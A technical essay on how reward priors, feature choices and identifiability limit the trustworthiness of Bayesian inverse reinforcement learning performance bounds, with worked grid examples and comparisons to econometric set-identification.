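# How reward priors, feature choices and hypothesis classes shape Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning bounds, and whether they can be tested

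## How a performance bound is computed from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. Engineers use it mainly to teach robots and other software agents tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify in a formula. Many reward functions usually lead to the same behaviour, so Bayesian IRL gives each candidate a probability. An analyst can use those probabilities to compute a performance bound, which is a figure that the learned behaviour's shortfall, measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward, probably does not exceed.

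Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave inverse reinforcement learning a probabilistic form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Brown and Niekum (2018) used it to bound performance in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and several later papers, all with Brown as an author, extend their algorithm. Their motivating case is a hospital robot that people have taught, by showing it what to do, to lift patients from their beds. The hospital would want to know, before putting the robot to work, how much worse its policy might be than the best possible one, by the standard the demonstrator had in mind. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. How far the bound should be trusted depends on choices the analyst made before seeing any demonstrations.

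### Rewards, policies and features

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. Brown (2020) uses chess as an example in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The states are board positions, the actions are legal moves, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. In IRL, every part of the MDP is known except the reward function.

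A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its expected return under R, written V(π, R), is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The policy loss is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy under evaluation, both under the same reward:

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

It is zero for a policy that is optimal under R and positive for any other.

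A reward function over thousands of states has thousands of unknowns, too many for a few demonstrations to determine. Analysts reduce the number by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state: R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. Suppose a robot crosses a floor of red and white cells, and the weights are −0.8 for red and −0.2 for white. A path over one red cell and two white ones then has a return of −1.2 before discounting. In general, the return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) holds the expected feature counts, the discounted number of times the policy meets each feature. Brown and Niekum point out that assuming a linear reward loses no expressive power, because the features can be any function of the state. But once the analyst has chosen the features, the hypothesis class, meaning all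 the reward functions the method can represent, contains only weighted sums of those features.

A bound also requires a limit on the scale of the reward weights. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every loss ten times as large, so behaviour alone cannot bound the loss. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if rewards are unbounded, transferring a demonstrated policy to a new environment can leave every available policy with an infinite worst-case loss. Brown and Niekum avoid this by fixing the sum of the absolute weights at 1, so the units of their bounds depend on that convention.

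### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

The demonstrations D are a list of state-action pairs, each recording what the demonstrator did in some state. Bayes' rule combines them with the reward prior P(R), the probability distribution over reward functions that the analyst assumes before seeing any demonstration:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The left-hand side is the reward posterior. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with reward R would have acted as the demonstrator did, and it requires a model of how people choose. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. The second assumption lets them treat each observed choice as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities. For a single choice they use what the literature now calls a softmax model:

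P(a | s, R) = exp(c·Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q*(s, b))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The confidence parameter c sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At c = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. If only two actions are available and their Q-values differ by 0.1, the demonstrator picks the better one with a probability of 73 percent at c = 10 and is almost certain to pick it at c = 100. Q-values are proportional to the weights, so doubling c has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling every weight. The value of c is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed.

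The posterior has no convenient closed form, so the method draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler starts at some weight vector and proposes a neighbouring one. It solves the decision process for the proposal to obtain the Q-values, then compares the posterior densities of the two vectors. It always moves to a more probable proposal, and it moves to a less probable one with probability equal to the proposal's density divided by the current vector's. Over many steps it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 100. Because successive draws resemble one another, they kept only every 20th step after that, which left about 495 sampled rewards.

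They also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. This practical fix departs from the stated model, in which ten independent observations of the same choice are stronger evidence than one.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward, so choosing a policy this way doesn't require the full posterior. The result holds because a policy's return is linear in the reward, which makes its average return over the posterior equal to its return under the mean reward. A performance bound depends on more than the mean because it concerns the tail of the losses, and two posteriors with the same mean can have very different tails.

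### The algorithm

Brown and Niekum base their bound on value-at-risk (VaR), a risk measure from finance. The α-VaR of the policy loss is the smallest value v such that the loss is at most v with posterior probability at least α. The analyst supplies the MDP without its reward, the policy to evaluate, the demonstrations, the confidence parameter c, the quantile α and an error rate δ. The algorithm then runs as follows.

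1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the reward posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy loss Z_i = V*(R_i) − V(π, R_i).
3. Sort the losses in ascending order, Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
4. Return Y_k, where k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − 1/2⌉ and z is the standard normal quantile at 1−δ.

The policy under evaluation can come from any source, such as hand-tuning or training on a different task. Most often it is the optimal policy for the most probable reward.

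With 1,000 samples, the natural estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 950th smallest loss. But a sample quantile falls below the true quantile about half the time, so it makes a poor upper bound. The algorithm therefore uses a larger loss, the kth smallest. The number of sampled losses below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1−α). To get k, the algorithm adds z standard deviations to the mean, subtracts 1/2 to correct for approximating a binomial count by a normal curve, and rounds up. For N = 1000, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the mean is 950, the standard deviation is √47.5 ≈ 6.89, and z ≈ 1.645. This gives 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, which rounds up to k = 961. The bound is the 961st smallest loss, or the 40th largest.

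| Samples N | Plain 0.95 quantile (rank) | Returned rank k at δ = 0.05 | k as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 495 | 471 | 478 | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 961 | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,536 | 95.4% |

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the binomial distribution directly. For the case above, a strict binomial count gives rank 962, since rank 961 carries only about 94 percent confidence. A difference of one place in a thousand hardly matters, but the approximation is worse with few samples. At N = 30 the formula returns the largest loss in the list, yet the largest of 30 independent draws has only a 79 percent chance of reaching the true 0.95-VaR. Even the largest loss gives 95 percent confidence only with at least 59 draws, so a bound computed from fewer should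 not be reported at that confidence level.

A small navigation task in the same 2018 paper, on a grid of red and white cells with a goal in the centre, shows how using a tail measure can change the policy. A single demonstration from one starting point shows that red is worse than white, but not how much worse. Under the maximum-likelihood reward, red is only marginally worse, and the best policy crosses some red cells on the way from a second starting point. Brown and Niekum then obtained a policy that avoids red by altering this one a state at a time, each time making the change that most reduced the 0.99-VaR, until no single change reduced it further.

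### The two probabilities in the result

The algorithm produces a bound such as "with 95 percent confidence, the 0.95-VaR of the policy loss is at most 0.9", in which the 95 percent and the 0.95 are almost unrelated probabilities.

The quantile α expresses a degree of belief about the reward. At α = 0.95, the posterior puts at least 95 percent of its weight on rewards under which the loss is no greater than the VaR, given the prior, the features, the model of the demonstrator and the demonstrations. If the true rewards vary from case to case exactly as the prior describes, and the demonstrators choose as the softmax model describes, then over many cases the loss will exceed the 0.95-VaR in at most 5 percent of them. Ramachandran and Amir assume the first part of this condition in their model, where the expert's reward comes from a prior distribution they call "known". Experimenters can guarantee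 the first part only in simulation, where they can draw the true reward from the assumed prior themselves. Brown and Niekum, who report high accuracy for their bounds, did this in their grid worlds.

The confidence level 1−δ describes the error from MCMC sampling. Rerunning the MCMC many times on the same inputs would give slightly different values of Y_k, about 95 percent of them at least as large as the posterior's true quantile. More computation shrinks this error towards zero, as the last column of the table shows.

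Even this narrower claim assumes independent samples, which MCMC does not produce. Thinning the chain to every 20th draw reduces the dependence but does not remove it. If 1,000 correlated draws carry as much information as 200 independent ones, the margin should be the one for N = 200, which puts the correct rank near the 975th loss instead of the 961st. The gap between those two losses can be large when the posterior has a long tail. An analyst who reports the 95 percent figure should also report an estimate of the effective sample size.

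Neither probability accounts for a wrong prior or a missing feature. If the demonstrator also cares about noise, but noise is not among the features, every sampled reward and every computed loss leaves it out, and the sorted list of losses gives no sign of the omission. Drawing more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.95 quantile of the wrong distribution.

### A bound without a prior

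A bound can also be computed without a prior. Brown and Niekum derive one as a baseline, the worst-case feature-count bound, which relies on returns being linear in the weights w. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and has feature counts μ*, the loss of the evaluated policy π is w·(μ* − μ(π)). The bound is the maximum of this loss over all weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The loss is largest when all the weight is on the feature whose counts differ most between the two policies, so the bound equals the largest absolute difference in any single feature count. An earlier result of Abbeel and Ng used the Euclidean length of the whole difference vector, which is never smaller.

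This bound uses no reward prior or confidence parameter, but it still depends on the chosen features. The maximum is taken only over weightings of those features, so a reward that depends on anything else can produce a larger loss than the "worst case". The guarantee also requires an optimal demonstrator and an accurate μ*, which the analyst has to estimate from complete trajectories, possibly many of them.

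The other drawback is pessimism. In a simulated driving task, Brown and Niekum gave both methods a single demonstration of a car changing lanes at random while avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They used each method to compute bounds for three policies and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
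| Avoids cars, prefers the right-hand lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last. Lane features are active far more often than the collision feature, so a harmless preference for one lane creates the largest difference in feature counts, and the bound allows for a demonstrator who cares only about lanes. The VaR bound uses the demonstrator's actions as evidence about the reward. A driver who keeps swerving around cars probably minds hitting them, so rewards that ignore collisions lose most of their posterior weight.

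By inverting a theorem of Syed and Schapire, Brown and Niekum calculated that this older type of bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound their own method gave with one. The comparison slightly favors the Bayesian method, because the older guarantee holds whatever the demonstrator's weights are, while the VaR bound holds only for weights that make up most of the posterior probability. With one demonstration, that posterior depends a good deal on the prior.

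### Later variants

A policy loss of 0.9, in units fixed by a convention about weights, means little to someone deciding whether to deploy a robot. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested dividing the loss by the optimal return, so that a bound of 5 percent would mean a return within 5 percent of the best. That ratio changes if one adds a constant to every reward, though such a shift leaves the ranking of policies alone in a task that runs forever. Trinh and colleagues instead divide by the gap between the optimal policy and a policy that picks actions uniformly at random:

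normalized loss = (V*(R) − V(π, R)) / (V*(R) − V(random, R))

Zero now means optimal and 1 means no better than random, whatever the scale or offset of the reward. Their robot stops asking for demonstrations once the VaR of this quantity falls below a threshold the user sets. They also bound the percentage improvement over an existing baseline policy, using a low quantile instead of a high one because the user wants a lower bound. They calculate this percentage by dividing by the baseline's return, so it needs care when that return is negative or close to zero.

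Every MCMC proposal in the 2018 method requires solving a decision process, which can take hours for a video game. To avoid this, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, replace the softmax over actions with a softmax over whole trajectories. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses rankings of demonstrations as data. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is exp(β·R(j)) / (exp(β·R(i)) + exp(β·R(j))), where R(j) is the summed reward along j and β has the same role as c. Evaluating a candidate reward then takes only a few multiplications. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard approach would have needed more than ten hours to draw one.

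Bayesian REX also bounds a different quantity, the return itself. The analyst computes the policy's return under every sampled reward and takes the 5th percentile as a lower bound, so there is no need to find the best policy for each sample. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out had the highest mean predicted return of the five policies tested, 102.5, but a true score of zero. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the four trained policies. The features in this variant come from a neural network trained on the demonstrations instead of being written by hand. They are still fixed before the Bayesian inference starts, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about them.

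### What the analyst supplies

All the Bayesian versions require the analyst to supply a reward prior, a list of reward features (handwritten or learned by a network), and the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true reward, so that some weighting of those features reproduces what the demonstrator wants. The confidence parameter is also an input, and a badly chosen value can invalidate the bound, but it describes how the demonstrator acts rather than what the demonstrator values.

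The founding papers say little about how much these choices matter. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior, one of several that Ramachandran and Amir offer, and left evaluating "the effects of alternative priors" to future work. Brown, Cui and Niekum used a uniform prior again the following year. Trinh and colleagues state that their method assumes the robot shares the demonstrator's features. They call this and their other requirements strong assumptions, but defend them as common in human-robot interaction research and increasingly realistic given recent work on aligning a robot's features with a person's.

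## Which part of the bound the demonstrations can settle

More demonstrations usually make a bound depend less on the reward prior, but only up to a point. Demonstrations provide information about the demonstrator's policy, and many reward functions can lead to the same policy. An analyst who knew that policy perfectly would still need the prior to weigh those reward functions against each other. The weighting affects the bound because those reward functions may imply very different losses for any other policy.

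### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function that would produce exactly the observed policy under the assumed model of the demonstrator. For the simplest model, an optimal demonstrator, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count a reward as feasible if no action in any state would do better than the expert's choice. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, passes this test for any expert because it makes all actions equally good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver may return such a degenerate reward, since the demonstrations do not rule it out. Every policy has zero loss under a constant reward, but some may have a large loss under another reward in the same feasible set.

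For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Metelli and colleagues use a formula from earlier work that covers all the feasible rewards:

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s]

Here s′ is the next state, and the last term applies only to actions the expert never takes. V can be any function of the state and the step number that is zero once the task is over, and A can be any nonnegative function. V(s) is the expert's expected return from s onwards, and A(s, a) is the expected return lost by taking a once in s and then following the expert.

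When we add up these rewards along a path, the V terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The loss of a policy π is therefore the expected sum of A(s, a) over the steps at which π takes an action the expert never takes. An optimal expert's demonstrations show only that these amounts are not negative, meaning that the actions are no better than the expert's, but the loss depends on how much worse they are.

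A softmax demonstrator takes an inferior action less often the worse it is, so the action frequencies carry information about how much worse each action is, and the feasible set is much smaller. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if the analyst knows the confidence parameter, a softmax policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is a function of the state. The agent gains reward for entering a state with a high Φ and loses it on leaving, so every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount. Redistribution moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects any policy's loss in the environment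 where the demonstrations were made.

### How the posterior divides

Write π_R for the policy that a demonstrator with reward R follows. The probability of the demonstrations depends on R only through this policy, so P(D | R) = P(D | π_R). The prior can also be written as a product, P(R) = P(π_R) · P(R | π_R), which is the probability of the policy times the probability of the reward given the policy. Putting both into Bayes' rule gives

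P(R | D) = P(π_R | D) · P(R | π_R)

The first factor is the posterior probability of the policy, which demonstrations sharpen. The second depends only on the prior. Two rewards in the same feasible set share the same first factor, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. This relative weighting within a feasible set is the part of the prior that demonstrations cannot revise. If the prior makes one reward twice as probable as another in the same set, it will still be twice as probable after a million demonstrations.

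With unlimited demonstrations covering every state, the first factor approaches 1 for the demonstrator's actual policy and 0 for every other. The posterior then becomes the prior restricted to the feasible set and rescaled so that it sums to 1. The α-VaR becomes the α-quantile of the policy loss under this restricted prior. At that point the demonstrations contribute only the boundary of the feasible set, and the prior determines where the quantile falls inside it. (Softmax policies form a continuum, so any single one has prior probability zero. For them, the restricted prior means the limit that the posterior approaches as the data narrow the range of policies.)

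*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a looser link between reward and policy, in which each reward gives a probability distribution over policies and the demonstrator's actions come from one of them. Demonstrations still bear on the reward only through the policy, so the same division holds after averaging over the policies that remain plausible. But the second factor is now proportional to P(π | R) · P(R), so the part that data cannot revise includes both the reward prior and the analyst's assumption about how rewards turn into policies.

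### The same problem in econometrics

Economists worked out this argument for models in which several sets of causal effects fit the same data equally well. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) observes that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model, given a proper prior on all its parameters, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) calls this an "unrevisable prior". Its main application is the structural vector autoregression, which economists use to estimate, for example, how output responds to a change in monetary policy. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) sets out the general factorization, each part of which has a counterpart in IRL.

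| Econometrics | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Structural parameter | Reward function |
| Reduced-form parameter, which fixes the distribution of the data | Demonstrator's policy |
| Identified set | Feasible set |
| Quantity of interest, such as the response of output | Policy loss |
| Prior on the structural parameter given the reduced form | Prior on the reward given the policy |

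One of the economists' warnings applies directly here. As Giacomini and colleagues explain, the posterior distribution of the policy loss can differ from the prior even when the demonstrations have not settled the loss, because the data can revise the first factor while the distribution's shape within the feasible set still comes from the prior. A better check than comparing the two distributions is to change the prior inside the feasible set and see whether the posterior moves.

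With unlimited data, they note, the usual Bayesian interval ends up strictly inside the identified set, so it leaves out some parameter values that fit the data perfectly. In the same way, the 0.95-VaR will often settle below the largest loss in the feasible set. If the demonstrator's true reward is one of those with a loss above the VaR, the bound will be too low, and further demonstrations will not correct it. Giacomini and Kitagawa respond by replacing the single unrevisable prior with a class of priors. In reward learning, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) minimizes the worst-case loss over the compatible rewards, and contrasts this with the Bayesian practice of minimizing the average loss under a known distribution.

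In IRL, how much of the prior the demonstrations cannot revise depends heavily on how we assume people choose, because the feasible set of reward functions is much larger for an optimal demonstrator than for a softmax demonstrator.

### The two-route example

A robot crosses a floor of red and white cells. Each white cell carries a penalty of 1, each red cell carries an unknown penalty r, and there is no discounting. Two routes differ in only one cell, which is white on one route and red on the other, and the demonstrator takes the route with the white cell. If the demonstrator is optimal, r is at least 1. Leaving out the tie at r = 1, the feasible set is every r greater than 1.

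The policy under evaluation later reaches a place where nobody has watched the demonstrator. It crosses one red cell there, although a detour over three white cells was available. The red cell costs r and the detour costs 3, so

loss = max(0, r − 3)

Both r = 2 and r = 10 fit the demonstration. At r = 2 the policy makes the right choice and its loss is zero, but at r = 10 its loss is 7.

Repeating the demonstration adds no information if the demonstrator is optimal. The likelihood of choosing white is 1 for every r above 1 and 0 for every r below it, so a hundred such choices have the same likelihood as one. Let q be the 0.95 quantile of the prior restricted to r > 1. Because the loss rises with r, the 0.95-VaR is max(0, q − 3). A prior with q = 8 gives a bound of 5 and one with q = 20 gives 17, regardless of how many times the white route is demonstrated.

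The largest loss in the feasible set depends on how the costs are scaled. If the cost of a white cell is fixed at 1, the largest loss is infinite. Under Brown and Niekum's normalization, which divides every cost by 1 + r, the loss becomes max(0, r − 3)/(1 + r), which stays below 1 however large r, the cost of a red cell, is.

A softmax demonstrator sometimes takes the red route, and the frequency of these errors does reveal r. The two routes differ in cost by r − 1, so the demonstrator takes the red one with probability

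p = 1 / (1 + exp(c(r − 1)))

Solving for r gives r = 1 + log((1 − p)/p)/c. The data determine only the product c(r − 1), so the analyst has to supply c to get r. Suppose a very long record shows the demonstrator on the red route 5 percent of the time.

| Assumed confidence parameter c | Inferred cost of a red cell | Loss of the evaluated policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.89 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 3.94 | 0.94 |
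| 2 | 2.47 | 0 |

For each c, the posterior shrinks to a single value of r as the record grows, and the reward prior stops affecting the result unless it excluded that value. The answer still varies from zero to nearly four white cells depending on c, which cannot be checked against this record, even though the bound looks as if the data had settled it. If the analyst also puts a prior on c, the result again depends on the prior, because every pair (c, r) with the same product c(r − 1) fits the record equally well.

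Another difficulty is that error-free demonstrations barely distinguish between high values of r. Suppose the demonstrator takes the white route 100 times out of 100, and c = 1. The probability of this record is about 3 in a million if r = 3, 0.988 if r = 10, and almost exactly 1 if r = 20. The record therefore makes low values of r implausible, which tends to raise the bound, but it is almost as likely at r = 10 as at r = 20. Value-at-risk depends on the upper tail of r, which the prior still largely determines.

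Deleting repeated state-action pairs, as Brown and Niekum did, also removes the record of how often the demonstrator chose each action. A record of 95 white trips and 5 red ones would shrink to one of each, and the likelihood would then be highest at r = 1, where the demonstrator is indifferent. The deletion may do little harm when there are only a few demonstrations, but when there are many and the demonstrator makes errors, it would pull the inferred reward towards indifference.

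*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) has a more reassuring theorem about the confidence parameter. An analyst who assumes the wrong value still ranks all policies correctly, although no other departure from the softmax model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The proof requires that the reward's scale be free to offset the error and that the analyst know the demonstrator's policy in every state. Neither condition holds in the two-route example, where the penalty for white fixes the scale and nobody has observed the demonstrator at the detour. As a result, the detour comes out better under c = 0.5 and the red cell under c = 2. Even where the theorem applies, the losses change with the scale, so a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct bound.

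Kim and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't need the softmax model. The analyst declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best return and keeps every reward consistent with that limit. In the example, a demonstrator who crosses red on 5 percent of trips falls short by an average of 0.05(r − 1) per trip. A declared limit of 0.1 implies that r is at most 3, so the evaluated policy loses nothing. A limit of 0.5 allows r to be as high as 11 and the loss as high as 8. The declared limit plays the role that c did, and the analyst cannot confirm it from the record of trips either.

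### When the ambiguity is harmless

A robot that copies an optimal demonstrator exactly, in the same environment and from the same starting states, has zero loss under every feasible reward, because the feasible set by definition contains only rewards for which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Its VaR is therefore zero at every quantile and under every prior, even if the analyst knows nothing about the size of the penalty for red.

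Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer to the analyst's question. For a performance bound, that answer is the loss of the evaluated policy. The part of the prior that the data cannot revise has no effect on the bound exactly when this loss is the same for all feasible rewards.

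A softmax demonstrator passes the test for every policy, not just for a copy of the demonstrator, if the environment stays the same and c is correct. The feasible rewards then differ only by shaping and redistribution, which leave all losses unchanged. Skalse calls this good news but adds that it requires a demonstrator who actually follows the model, which he considers unrealistic. The result also requires enough data to estimate the probability of rare errors in every state the demonstrator can reach, which a few demonstrations of lifting a patient out of bed won't provide.

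### Other policies and undemonstrated states

When the demonstrator is optimal, the harmless case is also the one in which a bound is least needed. For a policy that departs from the demonstrator's, the amounts A(s, a) matter, and the data determine only their sign. Skalse proves that optimal behaviour does not determine how a reward ranks the remaining policies, except in an environment with a single state and two actions. He argues that a finite environment allows only finitely many patterns of optimal actions but infinitely many rankings of policies, so some rewards must have the same optimal actions but rank policies differently.

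Starting states without demonstrations raise the same problem. Brown and Niekum average the loss over all possible starting states, even if the demonstrations come from only a few of them. They regard this as an advantage because it measures how well a policy generalizes. But Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal demonstrator leaves the reward in unvisited states unconstrained, except that the rewards for moving into those states must not make it worthwhile to leave the demonstrated path.

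The analyst's choice of features can also restrict the reward. In the two-route example, the demonstration constrains the weight of the red cell at the detour only because the analyst assumed that all red cells have the same weight. If that cell were blue and blue had a separate weight, the demonstrations would not constrain that weight, and the loss from crossing the cell would depend on the prior alone.

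### Changes in the environment

Engineers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Some of the ambiguity that was harmless in the first environment becomes harmful in the second. The table, based on results by Skalse, some with colleagues, shows whether each change to the reward can alter policy losses.

| Change to the reward | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
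|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant, in a task that never ends | No | No | No |
| Potential shaping | No | No | Yes |
| Redistribution among an action's outcomes | No | Yes | No |
| Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes, except for an optimal policy | Yes | Yes |

Shaping depends on the discount factor because the later decrease in reward, once discounted, has to cancel the earlier increase exactly. Suppose γ = 0.9, and a change to the reward function adds 90 for entering a state and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. The net effect is 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so behaviour doesn't change. At γ = 0.95, the same change makes the state worth 5 less, and multiplying both adjustments by a thousand would make it worth 5,000 less.

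Skalse illustrates redistribution with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal move right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for a straight move up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to go right yields an average reward of 1 under either function, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and no demonstration there could tell the two apart. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves in the direction it tries, going right is better under the first function but worse than going left under the second.

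He proves that this can happen after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. Some pairs of rewards that were indistinguishable before the change then differ by an amount arbitrarily close to the maximum his measure allows. The result shows only what is possible, and it allows rewards of any size. Small changes do less damage when the size of the rewards is limited. If at most 1 percent of the probability moves to different outcomes, the average reward for an action changes by at most 2 percent of the largest reward allowed, although these differences may add up over a long task.

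Redistribution also requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. Brown and Niekum let the reward depend only on the current state, which rules out redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strong result doesn't carry over to such rewards. Some ambiguity remains even with state-only rewards. Suppose every route to the goal passes through the same doorway after the same number of steps. The doorway's reward then changes every return by the same amount, so neither optimal nor softmax demonstrations can reveal it. If someone later opens a second doorway, the loss of a policy that keeps using the first depends on that unknown reward, unless the first doorway shares its features with cells that the demonstrator could avoid.

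State-only rewards bring a further problem when the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, an expert chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to either of two states. The expert takes the first action, which leads to state X slightly more than half the time, over the second, which leads to X exactly half the time. The expert must therefore value X at least as much as the other state. If the analyst's model puts the first action's probability of reaching X slightly below a half, the same choice implies the opposite preference. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the true and estimated feasible sets remain at least 1 apart however small this error is. The bounding algorithm takes the transition probabilities as given, so its bound would not account for the error.

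## Choosing a reward prior

Demonstrations narrow the reward down to the feasible set, and the prior determines where the bound falls inside it. An analyst therefore needs to justify the prior's shape within that set, especially its upper tail. Researchers usually justify a prior by describing what typical rewards look like, which does not address its shape there.

### The priors in use

Ramachandran and Amir treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, which they choose to suit the kind of task. An analyst with no opinion about the rewards can use a uniform distribution between a lowest and a highest possible value. If most states probably have a negligible reward, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero is more suitable. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it allows for many rewards near zero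 and a few large ones. For planning tasks, where a few goal states have high rewards and the other states have low ones, they propose a Beta distribution with most of its mass at the two ends of the range.

IRL algorithms that don't use Bayesian inference can still imply a reward prior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most earlier IRL algorithms can be described as searching for the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood. The original IRL algorithm corresponds to a Laplace prior, although its inventors never stated one.

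A Gaussian process prior specifies how strongly the rewards of two states correlate, usually according to how similar the states are, instead of treating them as independent. Evidence about one state therefore also shifts beliefs about similar states. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses such priors for a simulated spacecraft landing, a highway driving simulator and two Atari games. It sets the standard deviation of the reward to 50 for the landing, 1 for the driving and 0.5 for the Atari games, "to roughly track the magnitude of rewards" in each environment. Someone computing a bound for an unknown reward doesn't know that magnitude. Training adjusts the standard deviation in the landing and driving tasks, but the demonstrations can inform it only through the parts of the reward that they reveal.

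In their grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues use an independent Gaussian prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 3 for each state's reward, the same distribution from which they drew the true rewards. Their smaller example, a grid of nine cells, illustrates how much of a prior's uncertainty can remain after demonstrations. The prior standard deviation was 66 in every cell. After five demonstrations, the posterior standard deviation was still between 40 and 64 in at least five of the nine.

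Even a correct prior can make a good policy look dangerous. On 100 random grids of 64 cells each, the same researchers scaled returns so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward. Under the posterior, that best policy had an expected return of only 64, and its average return over the worst tenth of posterior rewards was −4. The demonstrations covered at most 25 cells. In the other cells, the posterior stayed close to the prior, which allowed many negative rewards, and the best policy did not avoid those cells.

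The analyst sometimes knows more about the demonstrator's skill than about their values, so some Bayesian methods put a prior on the confidence parameter, or on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. In the two-route example, a demonstrator who takes the red route on 5 percent of trips wastes an average of 0.05(r − 1) white-cell costs per trip. Suppose the analyst treats all values of r above 1 alike but gives the waste an exponential prior with mean 0.1. This prior on skill implies a prior on the cost of red, in which r − 1 has an exponential distribution with mean 2. The 0.95-VaR of the policy that crosses the red cell is then 4.0. Doubling the prior mean of the waste to 0.2 raises the bound to 10.0.

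If people have demonstrated similar tasks, a hierarchical model can treat the rewards in all the tasks as draws from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from the earlier tasks and use it as the prior for the next one. The earlier tasks have to offer trade-offs of different sizes, such as one red cell against five white ones. If they offered only a choice between one red and one white cell, every optimal demonstration would show only that red carries the larger penalty, and the upper tail of the common distribution would remain as uncertain as before.

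| Prior | Usual reason for it | What it implies about extreme rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a range | No opinion | As probable as any others, up to a hard limit |
| Gaussian | Most rewards are small | Very rare |
| Laplace | Most rewards are negligible, a few matter | Rare, but much less so than under a Gaussian |
| Beta, with mass at both ends | A few goals among many ordinary states | Common, up to a hard limit |
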